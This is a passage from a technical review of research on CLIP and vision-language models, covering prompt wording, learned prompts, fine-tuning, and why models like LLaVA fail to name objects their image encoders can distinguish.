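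|---|---|
| Original name, no template | 81.08% |
| Revised name, no template | 83.38% |
| "itap of a [revised name]" ("itap" is short for "I took a picture") | 84.53% |
| "a origami [revised name]" | 79.94% |
| Average of the vectors from eight templates, revised names | 85.09% |

Better names and templates together added 4 points, more than half of which came from the names. The choice of model mattered more. Even with the origami template, SigLIP 2 scored higher than the 77.01% that a large version of the original CLIP reached with its standard set of averaged templates.

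Volkov and colleagues also calculated that accuracy would rise to 89.96% if someone used the test labels to pick the best single template for each class. That figure overstates the hidden recognition, because some of the gain comes from matching wrong labels. For "polecat", the origami template scored 84% and the next best 52%, although ImageNet has no origami polecats. Only 32% of the images labelled "polecat" are labelled correctly.

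Classifying photographs without text shows more directly what the image vectors contain. For each test photograph, Volkov and colleagues found the labelled photographs with the most similar image vectors and took a majority vote. With ImageNet's whole training set to search, SigLIP 2 reached 86.61%, slightly more than with text prompts. With one labelled photograph per class it reached only 46.57%, and it needed between 250 and 500 per class to match the text prompts. These figures are averages, and for many classes one method was better than the other by 30 to 50 points. Where the vote was that much more accurate, the image vectors may separate the class well while its name produces a poorly placed text vector, although noisy labels can also cause such gaps.

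### Scientific and common names

The choice of name can matter far more for species. In *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023) replaced scientific names such as *Lepus timidus* with common English ones such as "mountain hare". They used OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP whose training data researchers can search. The figures below are for the larger of the two models they tested.

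| Dataset | Scientific names | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (200 birds) | 6.92% | 76.27% |
| Semi-Aves (200 birds) | 11.10% | 59.00% |
| Semi-iNaturalist (810 species of many kinds) | 9.21% | 20.17% |
| Flowers102 (102 flowers) | 77.28% | 73.49% |

The photographs and their vectors were the same in both columns, so OpenCLIP could already tell most of the CUB200 birds apart by their appearance. It lacked the link from the scientific name to that appearance. The prompt did not bring out this link, because the researchers looked up the common names in outside sources. A user who doesn't know that *Lepus timidus* is the mountain hare would have to look that up before writing the prompt.

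Parashar and colleagues attribute the low scores to scientific names missing from the training text. Only 468 of the 810 scientific names in Semi-iNaturalist occur there, and adding common names raises the number of covered species to 781. Missing names can't fully explain the low scores, though, since 190 of the 200 scientific names in CUB200 do occur and accuracy was still below 7%. The model probably learns a name only if it appears often enough and next to suitable pictures. Choosing whichever name was more frequent in the training text gave 76.70% accuracy on CUB200 and 78.95% on Flowers102, better than using either kind of name alone.

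In Semi-iNaturalist, switching from scientific to common names raised accuracy on birds from 6.10% to 37.62%, but plants were the exception, with accuracy falling from 10.83% to 9.40%. The training text contains 98 of the 102 scientific names in Flowers102, which is consistent with the good result on that dataset. Common names do little for many of the other species in Semi-iNaturalist, some of which may be too rare in the training images for the encoder to have learned them.

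### A red circle as a prompt

Text prompts don't change the image vector f, but a user can also edit the picture. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi drew a thin red circle around part of a photograph to direct CLIP to that region. The image encoder processes the circle with the rest of the photograph, so f changes even though the weights stay frozen.

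In one test, CLIP had to match the names of bird body parts, such as the beak, the crown and the left leg, to marked points in photographs. Random matching got 8.2% of the names right. Cropping the photograph around each point got 25.5%, and drawing a circle around each point in the full photograph got 58.2%. Unlike a crop, a circle keeps the surroundings that show which part of the bird is in view.

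The shape and colour of the mark also mattered. In a simpler version of the test, the best red circle scored 46.5%, compared with 36.3% for the best arrow or square and 34.5% for the best cross. Circles in other colours scored 40.8% to 43.3%. Shtedritski and colleagues think that CLIP learned the convention from people who circle things in pictures. They searched 6 million images from a dataset that overlaps with CLIP's training data, checked the 10,000 most likely candidates by hand and found such marks in 70, about 0.001% of the images searched. These rare examples were not enough for every model. Among CLIP models trained on the same 400 million pairs, a small one matched 19.1% of the bird parts and a large one matched 47.9%.

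The circle also brought out unwanted associations. The researchers had CLIP choose among positive, neutral and criminal descriptions for cropped photographs of people. In one large model, a red circle raised the share of criminal descriptions from 29.8% to 47.9%. The researchers suspect that the training data includes police footage and missing-person reports in which someone had circled a face.

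### CoOp's learned prompts

Zhou and colleagues wanted to avoid the trial and error of finding good wording. Their method, Context Optimization (CoOp), replaces the words of the template with M learned vectors and keeps the class name:

prompt for class i = [V]₁ [V]₂ … [V]_M [name of class i]

In the standard version, all classes share the same vectors. Each vector has 512 numbers, so the default of M = 16 vectors gives 16 × 512 = 8,192 trained numbers. As in other prompt tuning, training on labelled examples changes only these numbers, and both of CLIP's encoders stay frozen.

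Zhou and colleagues tested CoOp on 11 datasets with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 labelled images per class. On average, two images per class were enough to clearly beat handwritten prompts, and 16 raised accuracy by about 15 points. The gain was over 45 points on EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten kinds of land, over 20 on the textures of DTD, and 4.77 on ImageNet. CoOp improved accuracy least on OxfordPets and lowered it on Food101, which the researchers attributed to wrong labels and unnatural colours in Food101's training images. Handwritten prompts already do well on both datasets, so there was also less room for improvement.

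The learned vectors are hard to interpret. For OxfordPets, the words closest to them included "fluffy" and "paw", but the full sequences of words made no sense. Zhou and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from them.

### The drop on classes absent from tuning

A prompt like "satellite photo" specifies the kind of image, which should help CLIP recognize every class in a satellite dataset. If CoOp worked only by finding a better description of this kind, its gains would extend to classes absent from tuning. *GLAD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the standard test, which splits each dataset's classes into two halves and tunes on 16 images per class from one half.

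| Dataset | Tuned classes: zero-shot → CoOp | Absent classes: zero-shot → CoOp |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 56.48% → 92.19% | 64.05% → 54.74% |
| DTD (textures) | 53.24% → 79.44% | 59.90% → 41.18% |
| Flowers102 | 72.08% → 97.60% | 77.80% → 59.67% |
| ImageNet | 72.43% → 76.47% | 68.14% → 67.88% |
| OxfordPets | 91.17% → 93.67% | 97.26% → 95.29% |
| Food101 | 90.10% → 88.33% | 91.22% → 82.26% |
| Average of 11 datasets | 69.34% → 82.69% | 74.22% → 63.22% |

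CoOp gained 13 points on the classes it was tuned on and lost 11 on classes absent from tuning. Its training objective does nothing to preserve accuracy on the absent classes, so a prompt change that improves the vectors for "forest" and "river" may worsen the vector for "highway".

Adaptation can avoid this loss. In the same comparison, LoRA reached 84.47% on the tuned classes and stayed at the zero-shot level of 74.22% on the absent ones, even though it changes CLIP's weights. PromptSRC, which learns vectors for both encoders and regularises them to limit forgetting, reached 84.26% and 76.10%. Its gain of about 2 points on absent classes is a better guide to how much a learned prompt can improve CLIP's performance across a whole domain than CoOp's 13-point gain on tuned classes.

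In *A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that adjusting the prompt according to the class name helped with new classes. Adding this adjustment to five existing methods improved a combined score for tuned and new classes by 2.60% on average. Researchers had long assumed that prompts would generalise better if they depended on the image. CoCoOp, for example, uses a small network to adjust the learned vectors for each photograph. But when Zhang and colleagues replaced the image information with a single random vector, the same for every photograph, CoCoOp performed better. These results suggest that the drop in performance on new classes comes from how the prompt treats unfamiliar names, not from too little information about the picture.

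### When a learned prompt acts as a classifier

CoOp also has a version with separate learned vectors for each class. Tuning these vectors can create a new association between a name and the images it describes, as well as bring out one that CLIP already had.

If all vectors have length 1, cosine similarity is just the dot product, and CLIP prefers class i to class j when

(wᵢ − wⱼ) · f > 0

A linear classifier trained on the same image vectors learns a vector uᵢ and an offset bᵢ for each class, and prefers i to j when

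(uᵢ − uⱼ) · f + (bᵢ − bⱼ) > 0

The two rules are nearly the same. The linear classifier also has adjustable offsets and vector lengths, and uᵢ can point in any direction, whereas wᵢ has to be an output of the frozen text encoder. But each class has its own learned prompt vectors, so training can move one wᵢ without moving the others, and the class name does little more than set the starting point.

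Suppose two museums, the Alder and the Birch, opened after CLIP's training. For simplicity, let the vectors have two dimensions. Photographs of the Alder give f = (0.8, 0.6) and photographs of the Birch give f = (0.6, 0.8). CLIP has never encountered either name and gives both the text vector (0.71, 0.71). Every photograph then scores 0.99 with both names, so CLIP can only guess. Now suppose tuning on labelled photographs moves the Alder's text vector to (1, 0) and the Birch's to (0, 1). An Alder photograph now scores 0.8 for the Alder and 0.6 for the Birch, and the scores are reversed for a Birch photograph, so CLIP identifies every photograph correctly.

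The frozen image encoder already separated the two museums, but the labels taught CLIP which name belongs to which museum. If the encoder had produced (0.71, 0.71) for every photograph of either museum, CLIP would have given them all the same answer, whatever the two text vectors were. Its accuracy on equal numbers of photographs from each museum could not then have exceeded 50%. Class-specific prompts can also miss a distinction that the image vectors contain if no flat boundary separates the classes.

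Shared vectors are more constrained because the wᵢ can differ only through the class names. Placing 100 text vectors of 512 numbers each independently would take 51,200 adjustable numbers, and a shared prompt has 8,192. The ten classes of EuroSAT would take only 5,120, so the count alone does not rule out that a shared prompt teaches CLIP a good deal about them. The frozen text encoder still limits which arrangements of vectors are possible.

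The results of Zhou and colleagues fit this account. Class-specific vectors beat shared ones on cars, flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite images, but mostly did worse with fewer than eight images per class, as expected if they have more to learn from the labels. A linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors did about as well as shared-vector CoOp on textures and satellite images (EuroSAT). The image vectors therefore already separated the EuroSAT classes well, and much of CoOp's gain of over 45 points there could have come from matching class names to these existing groups of images.

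Shared prompts also preserve more of what CLIP learned about the class names. Zhou and colleagues tuned prompts on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches of the same classes. With four shared vectors, accuracy rose from 46.15% to 47.89%. A linear classifier, which doesn't use the names, scored 34.77%.

### Removing the knowledge first

Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, asked how much such methods depend on what CLIP learned about the classes in pretraining. They tried to erase that knowledge with a technique that estimates how important each weight is for the classes to be forgotten (F) and for other data (R). If F is more than α times R, it multiplies the weight by

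β = min(λR / F, 1)

where α and λ are settings chosen by the experimenter. This shrinks the weights that matter mainly for the unwanted classes. Zero-shot accuracy on the target dataset fell close to zero, while accuracy on unrelated datasets dropped by about 3 points or less. The researchers then tuned the altered model on labelled images of the forgotten classes and repeated this for seven datasets.

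| Method | Ordinary CLIP, average over 1–16 images per class | After removal, same average | After removal, 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 71.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% |
| LoRA | 74.9% | 19.2% | 30.4% |
| SEPRES | 75.4% | 56.4% | 76.9% |

CoOp's usual accuracy evidently depends on pretraining. The altered model learned something from sixteen labelled images per class, but far too little to replace what it had lost.

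SEPRES, the researchers' own method, did much better. It extends an earlier prompt-tuning method, SEP, by adding a learned vector for each class to the text encoder's output. SEP alone averaged 21.5% on the altered model. Because the added vectors don't have to pass through the text encoder, they come even closer to a linear classifier than class-specific prompts do. SEPRES can therefore attach names to whatever distinctions remain in the image vectors, although both SEP and SEPRES also learn prompts inside the image encoder, which changes the image vectors somewhat.

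The high score also suggests that the removal left much of the visual knowledge in place. To check the procedure, Kravets and colleagues trained small CLIP models on ImageNet without its dogs, birds or vehicles, and judged them similar to models that had learned these classes and then had them removed. CoOp averaged only 2.9% and 4.9% on the two kinds of model. But with 16 images per class, SEPRES reached 24.0% on models that had never seen the classes and 41.8% on those that had. Part of CoOp's collapse on the altered CLIP may therefore come from damage to the text side, which its prompts work through, rather than from a loss of visual distinctions.

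### Comparison with fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues also compared CoOp with fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder. On ImageNet, with 16 images per class, CoOp scored 62.95%, while fine-tuning scored 18.28%, far below the zero-shot score of 58.18%. Many later papers concluded that full fine-tuning fails when there are few labelled images.

*Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger, 2026) traced such failures to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The popular optimiser Adam divides each weight's update by an estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. With only a few images, the estimate is too small, so the updates are too large. On three datasets, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as that of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which doesn't divide by such an estimate. Scaling Adam's first step down to the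 size of SGD's raised Adam's average accuracy on six datasets from 14.51% to 76.03%, about the same as SGD's 74.93%.

With SGD, full fine-tuning worked well even with one labelled image per class. These are the results for a mid-sized CLIP model:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | 1 image per class | 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.2% | 73.8% | 92.2% |
| DTD (textures) | 44.4% | 53.7% | 72.0% |
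| ImageNet | 66.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Food101 | 85.2% | 85.8% | 87.2% |
| Average of 11 datasets | 64.1% | 72.8% | 83.0% |

Mrabah and colleagues found that fine-tuning with SGD had a higher average than CoOp and the other lightweight methods they tested, for every model size and number of images. For a smaller CLIP model with one image per class, fine-tuning averaged 67.7% and CoOp averaged 63.4%.

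Like CoOp's gains, those from fine-tuning were largest on satellite images and very small on food, as expected if both methods mainly correct poor matches between names and images. But fine-tuning also changes the image encoder, so its extra accuracy may come partly from distinctions that the original image vectors did not contain.

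## Why do models fail to name objects that their image encoders can tell apart?

LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, but in 2024 it usually could not name the objects that CLIP recognised. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) showed LLaVA-1.5-7B photographs from ImageNet and asked, "What type of object is in this photo?" The reply contained the correct class name for 22.8% of the photographs, while CLIP, using the same image encoder, picked the correct class for 74.8%.

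The tasks differed because CLIP chose from ImageNet's 1,000 class names, while LLaVA had no list and could reply with anything. If LLaVA answered "dog" for a photograph of a beagle, that counted as an error, but CLIP could not make this mistake because ImageNet has no class called "dog". Most open VLMs of the time accepted only about 4,000 tokens of input, too few to list all 1,000 names.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause by testing one explanation after another. These are their main results on ImageNet:

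| Test | Possible answers | Labelled ImageNet photographs used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, free reply | Any text | None | 22.8% |
| LLaVA, scoring every class name | 1,000 classes | None | 35.3% |
| The same with guidance | 1,000 classes | None | 47.6% |
| CLIP, matching image and text | 1,000 classes | None | 74.8% |
| Linear probe on LLaVA's last layer | 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 77.1% |
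| Linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors | 1,000 classes | 1.28 million | 85.2% |
| LLaVA with retrained projector, free reply | Any text | 1.28 million | 85.7% |

The fairest comparison without labelled photographs is between LLaVA's 47.6% and CLIP's 74.8%, since both had to choose from the same classes. The gap is 27 points, about half of the original 52.

### Wording and the choice of answer

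Rewording the question made little difference. "Identify the object in this image" gave 19.7%, and "What is the main object depicted in this photograph?" gave 21.6%. Accepting synonyms of the class names raised the original score by only 1.8 points. Only three wordings were tested, so a better one may exist, but nothing suggests that ordinary rephrasing would close the gap.

Asking models to think step by step had mixed effects. On Flowers102, with all 102 names in the prompt, it raised LLaVA's accuracy from 10.2% to 18.1%, still far below CLIP's 76.0%. It lowered the accuracy of BLIP-2, another VLM, from 14.2% to 8.5%.

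Shortening the list of candidate names helped much more. When the prompt listed only the correct ImageNet class and one random alternative, LLaVA was right 94.3% of the time and CLIP 99.8%. With 100 names, LLaVA fell to 46.6% and CLIP only to 92.7%. Difficulty with long lists may explain part of LLaVA's drop, but it can't explain the results on flowers, where LLaVA scored only 67.1% with two names to choose from, against 96.9% for CLIP.

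To avoid both the long list and the free reply, Zhang and colleagues computed how probable LLaVA considered each class name as an answer and took the highest. Some names have an advantage in this test because the language model finds them likely whatever the photograph shows. Classifier-free guidance corrects for this by also computing the probabilities without the image:

score = t × p(name | image, question) + (1 − t) × p(name | question)

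Suppose t is 2 and the photograph shows a guinea pig. "Hamster" has a probability of 0.30 with the image and 0.25 without it, and "guinea pig" has 0.20 with the image and 0.01 without it. The scores are 2 × 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.35 for "hamster" and 2 × 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.39 for "guinea pig", so the correct name has the higher score.

Guidance raised accuracy from 35.3% to 47.6% in a sample of 1,000 photographs. It changed no weights and used no labelled examples, so this is good evidence that the model could recognise some objects it had failed to name in its free replies. But the method needs a list of possible answers and a separate calculation for each, which makes it about 1,000 times slower than asking the question once.

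### What the last layer contains

LLaVA might have lost the information needed to tell classes apart between the encoder and the answer. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a linear probe on the language model's last layer. The probe's accuracy was 77.1% using the average of the vectors from all positions, and 76.9% using only the vector at the final position, where the model begins its answer. The comparable figure for CLIP's own vectors is 85.2%, so LLaVA had lost some of the information but kept most of it.

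The final position matters because the model predicts the first word of its reply from the vector at that position. In a similar test on Flowers102, a probe at the final position reached 94.5% accuracy, while probes at five positions inside the image reached only 17% to 26%. The model had therefore gathered the information about the flower at the position where it starts its reply, yet its written answers were correct for only 5.9% of the photographs.

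However, the probe had an advantage over the language model. It learned from 1.28 million labelled photographs which vectors belong to which class, and it only had to output a class number. LLaVA might not have learned to connect every class to its name.

A readout can work with far fewer labels. In *Enhancing Few-Shot Vision-Language Classification with Large Multimodal Model Features*, Mitra, Huang and colleagues used about 20 labelled examples per class and left all the weights frozen. They averaged each attention head's output over the examples of each class, so that an input could be assigned to the class whose average was most similar to the head's output. They kept the 20 heads that classified the examples best and combined their votes to classify new inputs.

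When Qwen2-VL-7B chose among 16 ImageNet classes, its written answers were 84.4% correct and the vote was 97.6% correct. When LLaVA-OneVision-7B chose among four flower names, the figures were 83.2% and 99.6%. These tasks are much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, but with 20 examples per class, the readout has less opportunity to learn the distinctions itself.

By contrast, putting four labelled examples into the prompt lowered Qwen2-VL's score on the ImageNet task from 84.4% to 43.8%. Mitra and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the later training on questions and answers, had weakened the model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

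### Retraining only the projector

Another possible explanation was the training objective. VLMs learn to predict the next token of a text, whereas image classifiers learn to choose among fixed classes. To test this, Zhang and colleagues turned each ImageNet label into a short text consisting of the question and the class name, and trained LLaVA on these texts with its usual objective. They trained only the projector and kept the vision encoder and language model frozen.

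Accuracy rose from 22.8% to 85.7%, slightly above the 85.2% of a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors. On Flowers102 it rose from 5.9% to 97.6%, and on StanfordCars from 0% to 90.4%. So predicting text did not prevent the model from learning to classify. Training the language model with LoRA as well added at most 0.3 points on the three smaller datasets, and on ImageNet it became unstable and failed.

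LLaVA-1.5's projector has two layers. They convert CLIP's vectors of 1,024 numbers into vectors of width 4,096, which takes about

1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 21 million weights

Training only the projector, which is 0.3% of the size of the 7-billion-parameter language model, took LLaVA from naming fewer than a quarter of the objects to naming most of them. The frozen language model could already write the names when it received suitable vectors, but the original projector had not supplied those vectors.

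This result alone does not prove that the language model linked those vectors to any knowledge of the objects. The new projector might only have triggered the right strings of letters, as trained input vectors can. Asking the model for facts about the objects is a better test.

### Fixed and image-dependent prompts

From the language model's point of view, a new projector resembles a learned prompt, because only the input vectors change. Let Z be the vectors from the vision encoder, g the original projector, g′ the retrained one, Q the question and P a soft prompt. The language model's input is then one of the following:

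- Original model: g(Z), Q
- With a soft prompt: P, g(Z), Q
- With a retrained projector: g′(Z), Q

The soft prompt P is the same for every photograph, whereas the change from g(Z) to g′(Z) depends on the photograph. The retrained projector can therefore give the language model different vectors for a guinea pig and a hamster. If the original projector produced identical vectors for both animals, no soft prompt could make the model tell them apart, but a retrained projector could, provided that the encoder's vectors differed.

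LLaVA's projector loses some information. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the vectors before and after the projector. Accuracy on 200 bird species fell from 79.8% to 73.2%, and the average loss over five datasets was 3.4 points. Most distinctions evidently survived, so they would still have been available to a soft prompt.

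The Frozen system of Tsimpoukelli and colleagues shows the difference between a constant prompt and one that depends on the image. It feeds a frozen language model two vectors per image, which they describe as prefix tuning with a prefix computed from each image. As a control, they trained a version on blacked-out images, which makes the prefix constant. After training that included VQAv2 questions, the control answered 39.1% of the test questions correctly, and the version with real images answered 48.4%. A model with a constant prompt can therefore do quite well using the questions alone. This result does not limit what soft prompts can achieve in LLaVA, where the prompt is added to the image vectors instead of replacing them.

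Zhang and colleagues suggest that prefix tuning may work in VLMs because the small projector succeeded. That doesn't follow from the projector's size, since a soft prompt of ten vectors has about 500 times fewer trained parameters than the projector and cannot adapt to the photograph. Experiments with soft prompts, including some on tasks that require no names, test directly whether such a prompt can still succeed.

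Training the projector still counts as fine-tuning, because the projector's weights are part of the VLM. A user can't simply leave this change out of the next request, as they could with a soft prompt.

### How often the training data mentions a class

If LLaVA kept the information and could learn to express it, the remaining possible explanation was its training data. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class name occurred in the text that accompanied LLaVA's training images. LLaVA correctly named 82.7% of the photographs from classes with more than 10,000 mentions, but only 3.0% of those from classes with fewer than 10.

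The rank correlation between how often a class was mentioned and LLaVA's accuracy on it was 0.76, where 1 means that both put the classes in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. CLIP's accuracy on the same classes had a correlation of −0.13 with LLaVA's mention counts, so the rarely mentioned classes were not simply harder to recognise. After LLaVA was trained on ImageNet, which has roughly equal numbers of photographs per class, its correlation fell to −0.02.

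The correlation alone could have other explanations. Names that are common in LLaVA's data are probably also common in the language model's earlier training text. Rare names may also be more specific, so a model replying freely tends to give a broader term and fail the test. The training experiments are stronger evidence because adding labelled photographs raised accuracy. But they used about 1,280 photographs per class and do not show how many are needed.

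The new data could be captions that included the class name instead of classification exercises. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write captions such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass" and trained LLaVA on them.

| Training data | Flowers102 | StanfordCars | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 5.9% | 0.0% | 47.1% |
| Captions that include the name | 92.0% | 85.4% | 95.7% |
| Question and class name | 97.6% | 90.4% | 97.5% |

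Captions worked nearly as well, so pairing names with images mattered most. The language model's training text contained many of these names, and CLIP had learned to separate most of the classes, but LLaVA needed examples that linked the names to the images.

Yu and colleagues asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about bird species, with "yes" the correct answer to half the questions. Accuracy was close to 90% for some species and about 30% for others, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples per species made accuracy consistently high. But they found almost none of these species in LLaVA's original training data, so differences in frequency there could hardly explain the uneven results. They attribute the unevenness largely to what the language model had learned about the names from text. They inferred this by elimination, but it suggests that mentions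 in the image-text data are only part of the explanation.

### From names to facts

Naming an object more accurately is useful if it also lets the language model retrieve facts about the object. To test this, Zhang and colleagues built ImageWikiQA, which contains 2,000 multiple-choice questions about ImageNet photographs. In one question, the model is given a photograph of a guinea pig and must choose the native region of "this object" from South America, Africa, Asia and Australia.

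GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles about the classes. The researchers kept only those that GPT-4 answered correctly when given the class name and could not guess without it. Random guessing gives 25%, while four people who had the class name and the article answered 96.5% correctly, which suggests that most questions were sound.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | ImageWikiQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, with photograph | 38.0% |
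| Original model, with correct class name | 55.9% |
| Trained on ImageNet only, with photograph | 30.6% |
| Trained on ImageNet and LLaVA's instruction data, with photograph | 49.8% |

Supplying the name raised the original model's score by 17.9 points. Mixed training combined the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs with LLaVA's original 665,000 instruction examples, and again changed only the projector. It raised the score by 11.8 points without supplying the name, about two-thirds of the gain from supplying it.

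The ImageNet examples contained class names but no facts about native regions or habitats, and the language model's weights stayed the same. The new image vectors must therefore have activated knowledge already in the language model, not just the spelling of the class name. Extra training on the instruction data probably does not explain the gain, since scores on three other benchmarks hardly changed. The test photographs came from the classes used in training, so the result does not show that the gain extends to other objects.

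Even when given the correct name, LLaVA missed 44% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the limited world knowledge of its 7-billion-parameter language model, which better recognition would not improve.

Training on ImageNet alone lowered the score to 30.6%, not far above guessing. Zhang and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities while learning a new task. The term can mislead here because their successful ImageNet run changed only the projector. If this is the model they tested, the language model still contained all its facts. More likely, the new projector produced image vectors that made the model answer with a class name whatever the question was, which made the facts harder to elicit.

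Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern in an InternVL model. Further training on fine-grained categories alone lowered its score on questions about documents from 42.4% to 20.4%. When they mixed the same data with general instruction examples, the model scored 41.1% on those questions and named bird species just as well, with 83.8% correct compared with 83.3% after training on the fine-grained data alone.

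### How much of the gap remains in newer models

Part of the gap came from how researchers measured it. The original test searched each reply for the exact class name. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instead used a text encoder to match each free-form reply to the class name with the most similar vector. They also relabelled the photographs of 625 ImageNet classes, leaving out most wild animals because telling them apart requires expert knowledge. If a photograph showed several objects, any of their names counted as correct.

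| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 62.0% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 82.4% |
| SigLIP 2, a dual-encoder model | 84.1% | 87.1% |

Correcting the labels shrank the gap between Qwen3-VL and SigLIP 2 from 15 points to 10, and the gap between GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 from 8 to 5. Faulty labels had therefore exaggerated a real gap. Kisel and colleagues did not retest LLaVA-1.5, whose score of 22.8% would probably also rise with the better matching.

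They also showed how much a multiple-choice score depends on which wrong options are offered. On 625 photographs, judged by the original labels, GPT-4o got 99.6% right when the three wrong options were random and 90.7% when they were classes that an image classifier often confused with the correct one. With all 1,000 class names in the prompt, it got 74.7%.

Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, tested 15 VLMs with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ImageNet, flowers, pets and food. To make the questions difficult, they offered the correct name alongside the four wrong names that another CLIP-type model rated most similar to the photograph. Molmo averaged 68.4%, while its encoder, the same CLIP model that LLaVA uses, scored 86.7%. Qwen2-VL did best of the VLMs with 87.9%, which was still 4.6 points below its own encoder.

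General VLM benchmarks had not revealed these differences. CogVLM and a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT model both averaged about 48% on eight such benchmarks, but CogVLM scored 77.3% on naming and the LLaVA-NeXT model scored 58.1%.

To find out what makes a VLM better at naming, Ghosh and colleagues started with a LLaVA-type model without caption pretraining and added one change at a time. General accuracy in the table below is the average of three multiple-choice benchmarks.

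| Model | Naming | General |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna language model, CLIP encoder, no caption pretraining | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| + projector pretrained on captions | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| + Qwen2 in place of Vicuna | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| + stronger encoder (DFN-CLIP) | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| + language model also trained during caption pretraining | 73.4% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, for comparison | 87.9% | 62.4% |

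A better language model improved both naming and general accuracy, while a better encoder mainly improved naming. Training the language model during caption pretraining, instead of keeping it frozen until the next stage, improved naming by an average of 5.5 points across two caption datasets and left general accuracy almost unchanged.

A difference in training data probably reconciles that gain with the earlier finding that retraining the projector is enough. The earlier experiment used many labelled photographs of every class in the test. Ghosh and colleagues used fewer than a million general captions, many of which probably mentioned none of the tested classes. With such data, the language model apparently has to adapt too for the VLM to learn as much as possible from each example.

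Caption quality mattered little. Web captions averaging 10 words worked about as well as human descriptions averaging 169. The final round of instruction tuning also had a small effect. Replacing Qwen2-VL's own instruction data with LLaVA's lowered naming accuracy by 2.4 points.

That left a gap of about 12 points between the best model in the series and Qwen2-VL. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the amount of pretraining, since Qwen2-VL was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and their models on 200 to 400 million. They did not have the resources to test this, and the models also differ in architecture.

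More data has not solved this naming problem in specialised fields. Yu and colleagues found that a linear classifier on Qwen3-VL's visual vectors identified 96.0% of remote-sensing images, while the model itself answered only 71.3% of multiple-choice questions about them correctly. Each had an advantage, since the classifier was trained on labelled examples and the model could see the answer options. But for dog breeds, the classifier scored 77.3% and the model 96.3%. The researchers conclude that the names of specialised categories rarely appear in VLMs' training data, and they report that fine-tuning on specialised data helped substantially. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) likewise finds that two VLMs made errors on three visual attributes mainly because they failed to use information they had encoded.

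The most recent results on species names are much worse than those on everyday objects. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open VLMs, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 models, on 100,000 photographs of organisms from ten groups. Average accuracy fell from 72% for the phylum, a very broad category such as arthropods, to 12% for the scientific name. Larger models did better mostly on the broad categories.

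The best VLM gave the correct scientific name for 26.9% of the photographs, compared with 54.4% for BioCLIP-2, a dual-encoder model trained on the collection the photographs came from. None of the VLMs uses BioCLIP-2 as its encoder, so their own encoders may never have learned to tell the species apart. The VLMs may instead lack the link from a species' appearance to its name, as LLaVA did for many ImageNet classes.

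## Can a learned prompt recover visual information that a probe finds in the model?

Retraining the projector fixed most of LLaVA's naming errors, but a soft prompt is a much smaller change. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested whether one can make a VLM use the visual information its encoder captures. Their tasks require no knowledge of names or facts. They applied direct readouts, soft prompts and fine-tuning to the same models.

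### Six tasks about appearance

Fu and colleagues compared four VLMs that differ only in their vision encoder. Each uses a two-layer projector and Vicuna v1.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The encoders are CLIP and SigLIP, trained on image-text pairs; IN-1k, trained to classify ImageNet photographs; and DINOv2, trained on images without labels or captions. Each encoder's weights stayed unchanged when it was joined to Vicuna, so the encoder inside each VLM is identical to the stand-alone version.

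| Task | What the model has to decide | How the researchers read the encoder directly |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level matching | Which of four points matches a marked point in another photograph of the same scene | Most similar vector |
| Semantic correspondence | Which of four points marks the same part of a similar object, such as another cat's left ear | Most similar vector |
| Object affordance | Which of four points has the same function, such as a handle | Most similar vector |
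| Depth | Which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera | Depth estimates from an added network |
| Art style | Which of two paintings matches the style of a third | Most similar texture statistics |
| 3D object awareness | Which of three or four pictures shows a different object | Picture least similar to the others |

The three point-matching tasks use cosine similarity and need no training. If the vector at the marked point has a similarity of 0.31 with point A, 0.72 with B, 0.40 with C and 0.28 with D, the readout picks B. For art style, the researchers computed

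G = F · Fᵀ

where each column of F is the vector of one image patch. G records which features occur together anywhere in the painting and discards their locations. The readout picks the painting whose G is closest to that of the reference.

Only the depth readout needed training. Fu and colleagues attached a network called a DPT head to four layers of the encoder and trained it on indoor photographs with known depths. They then averaged its depth estimates inside each box.

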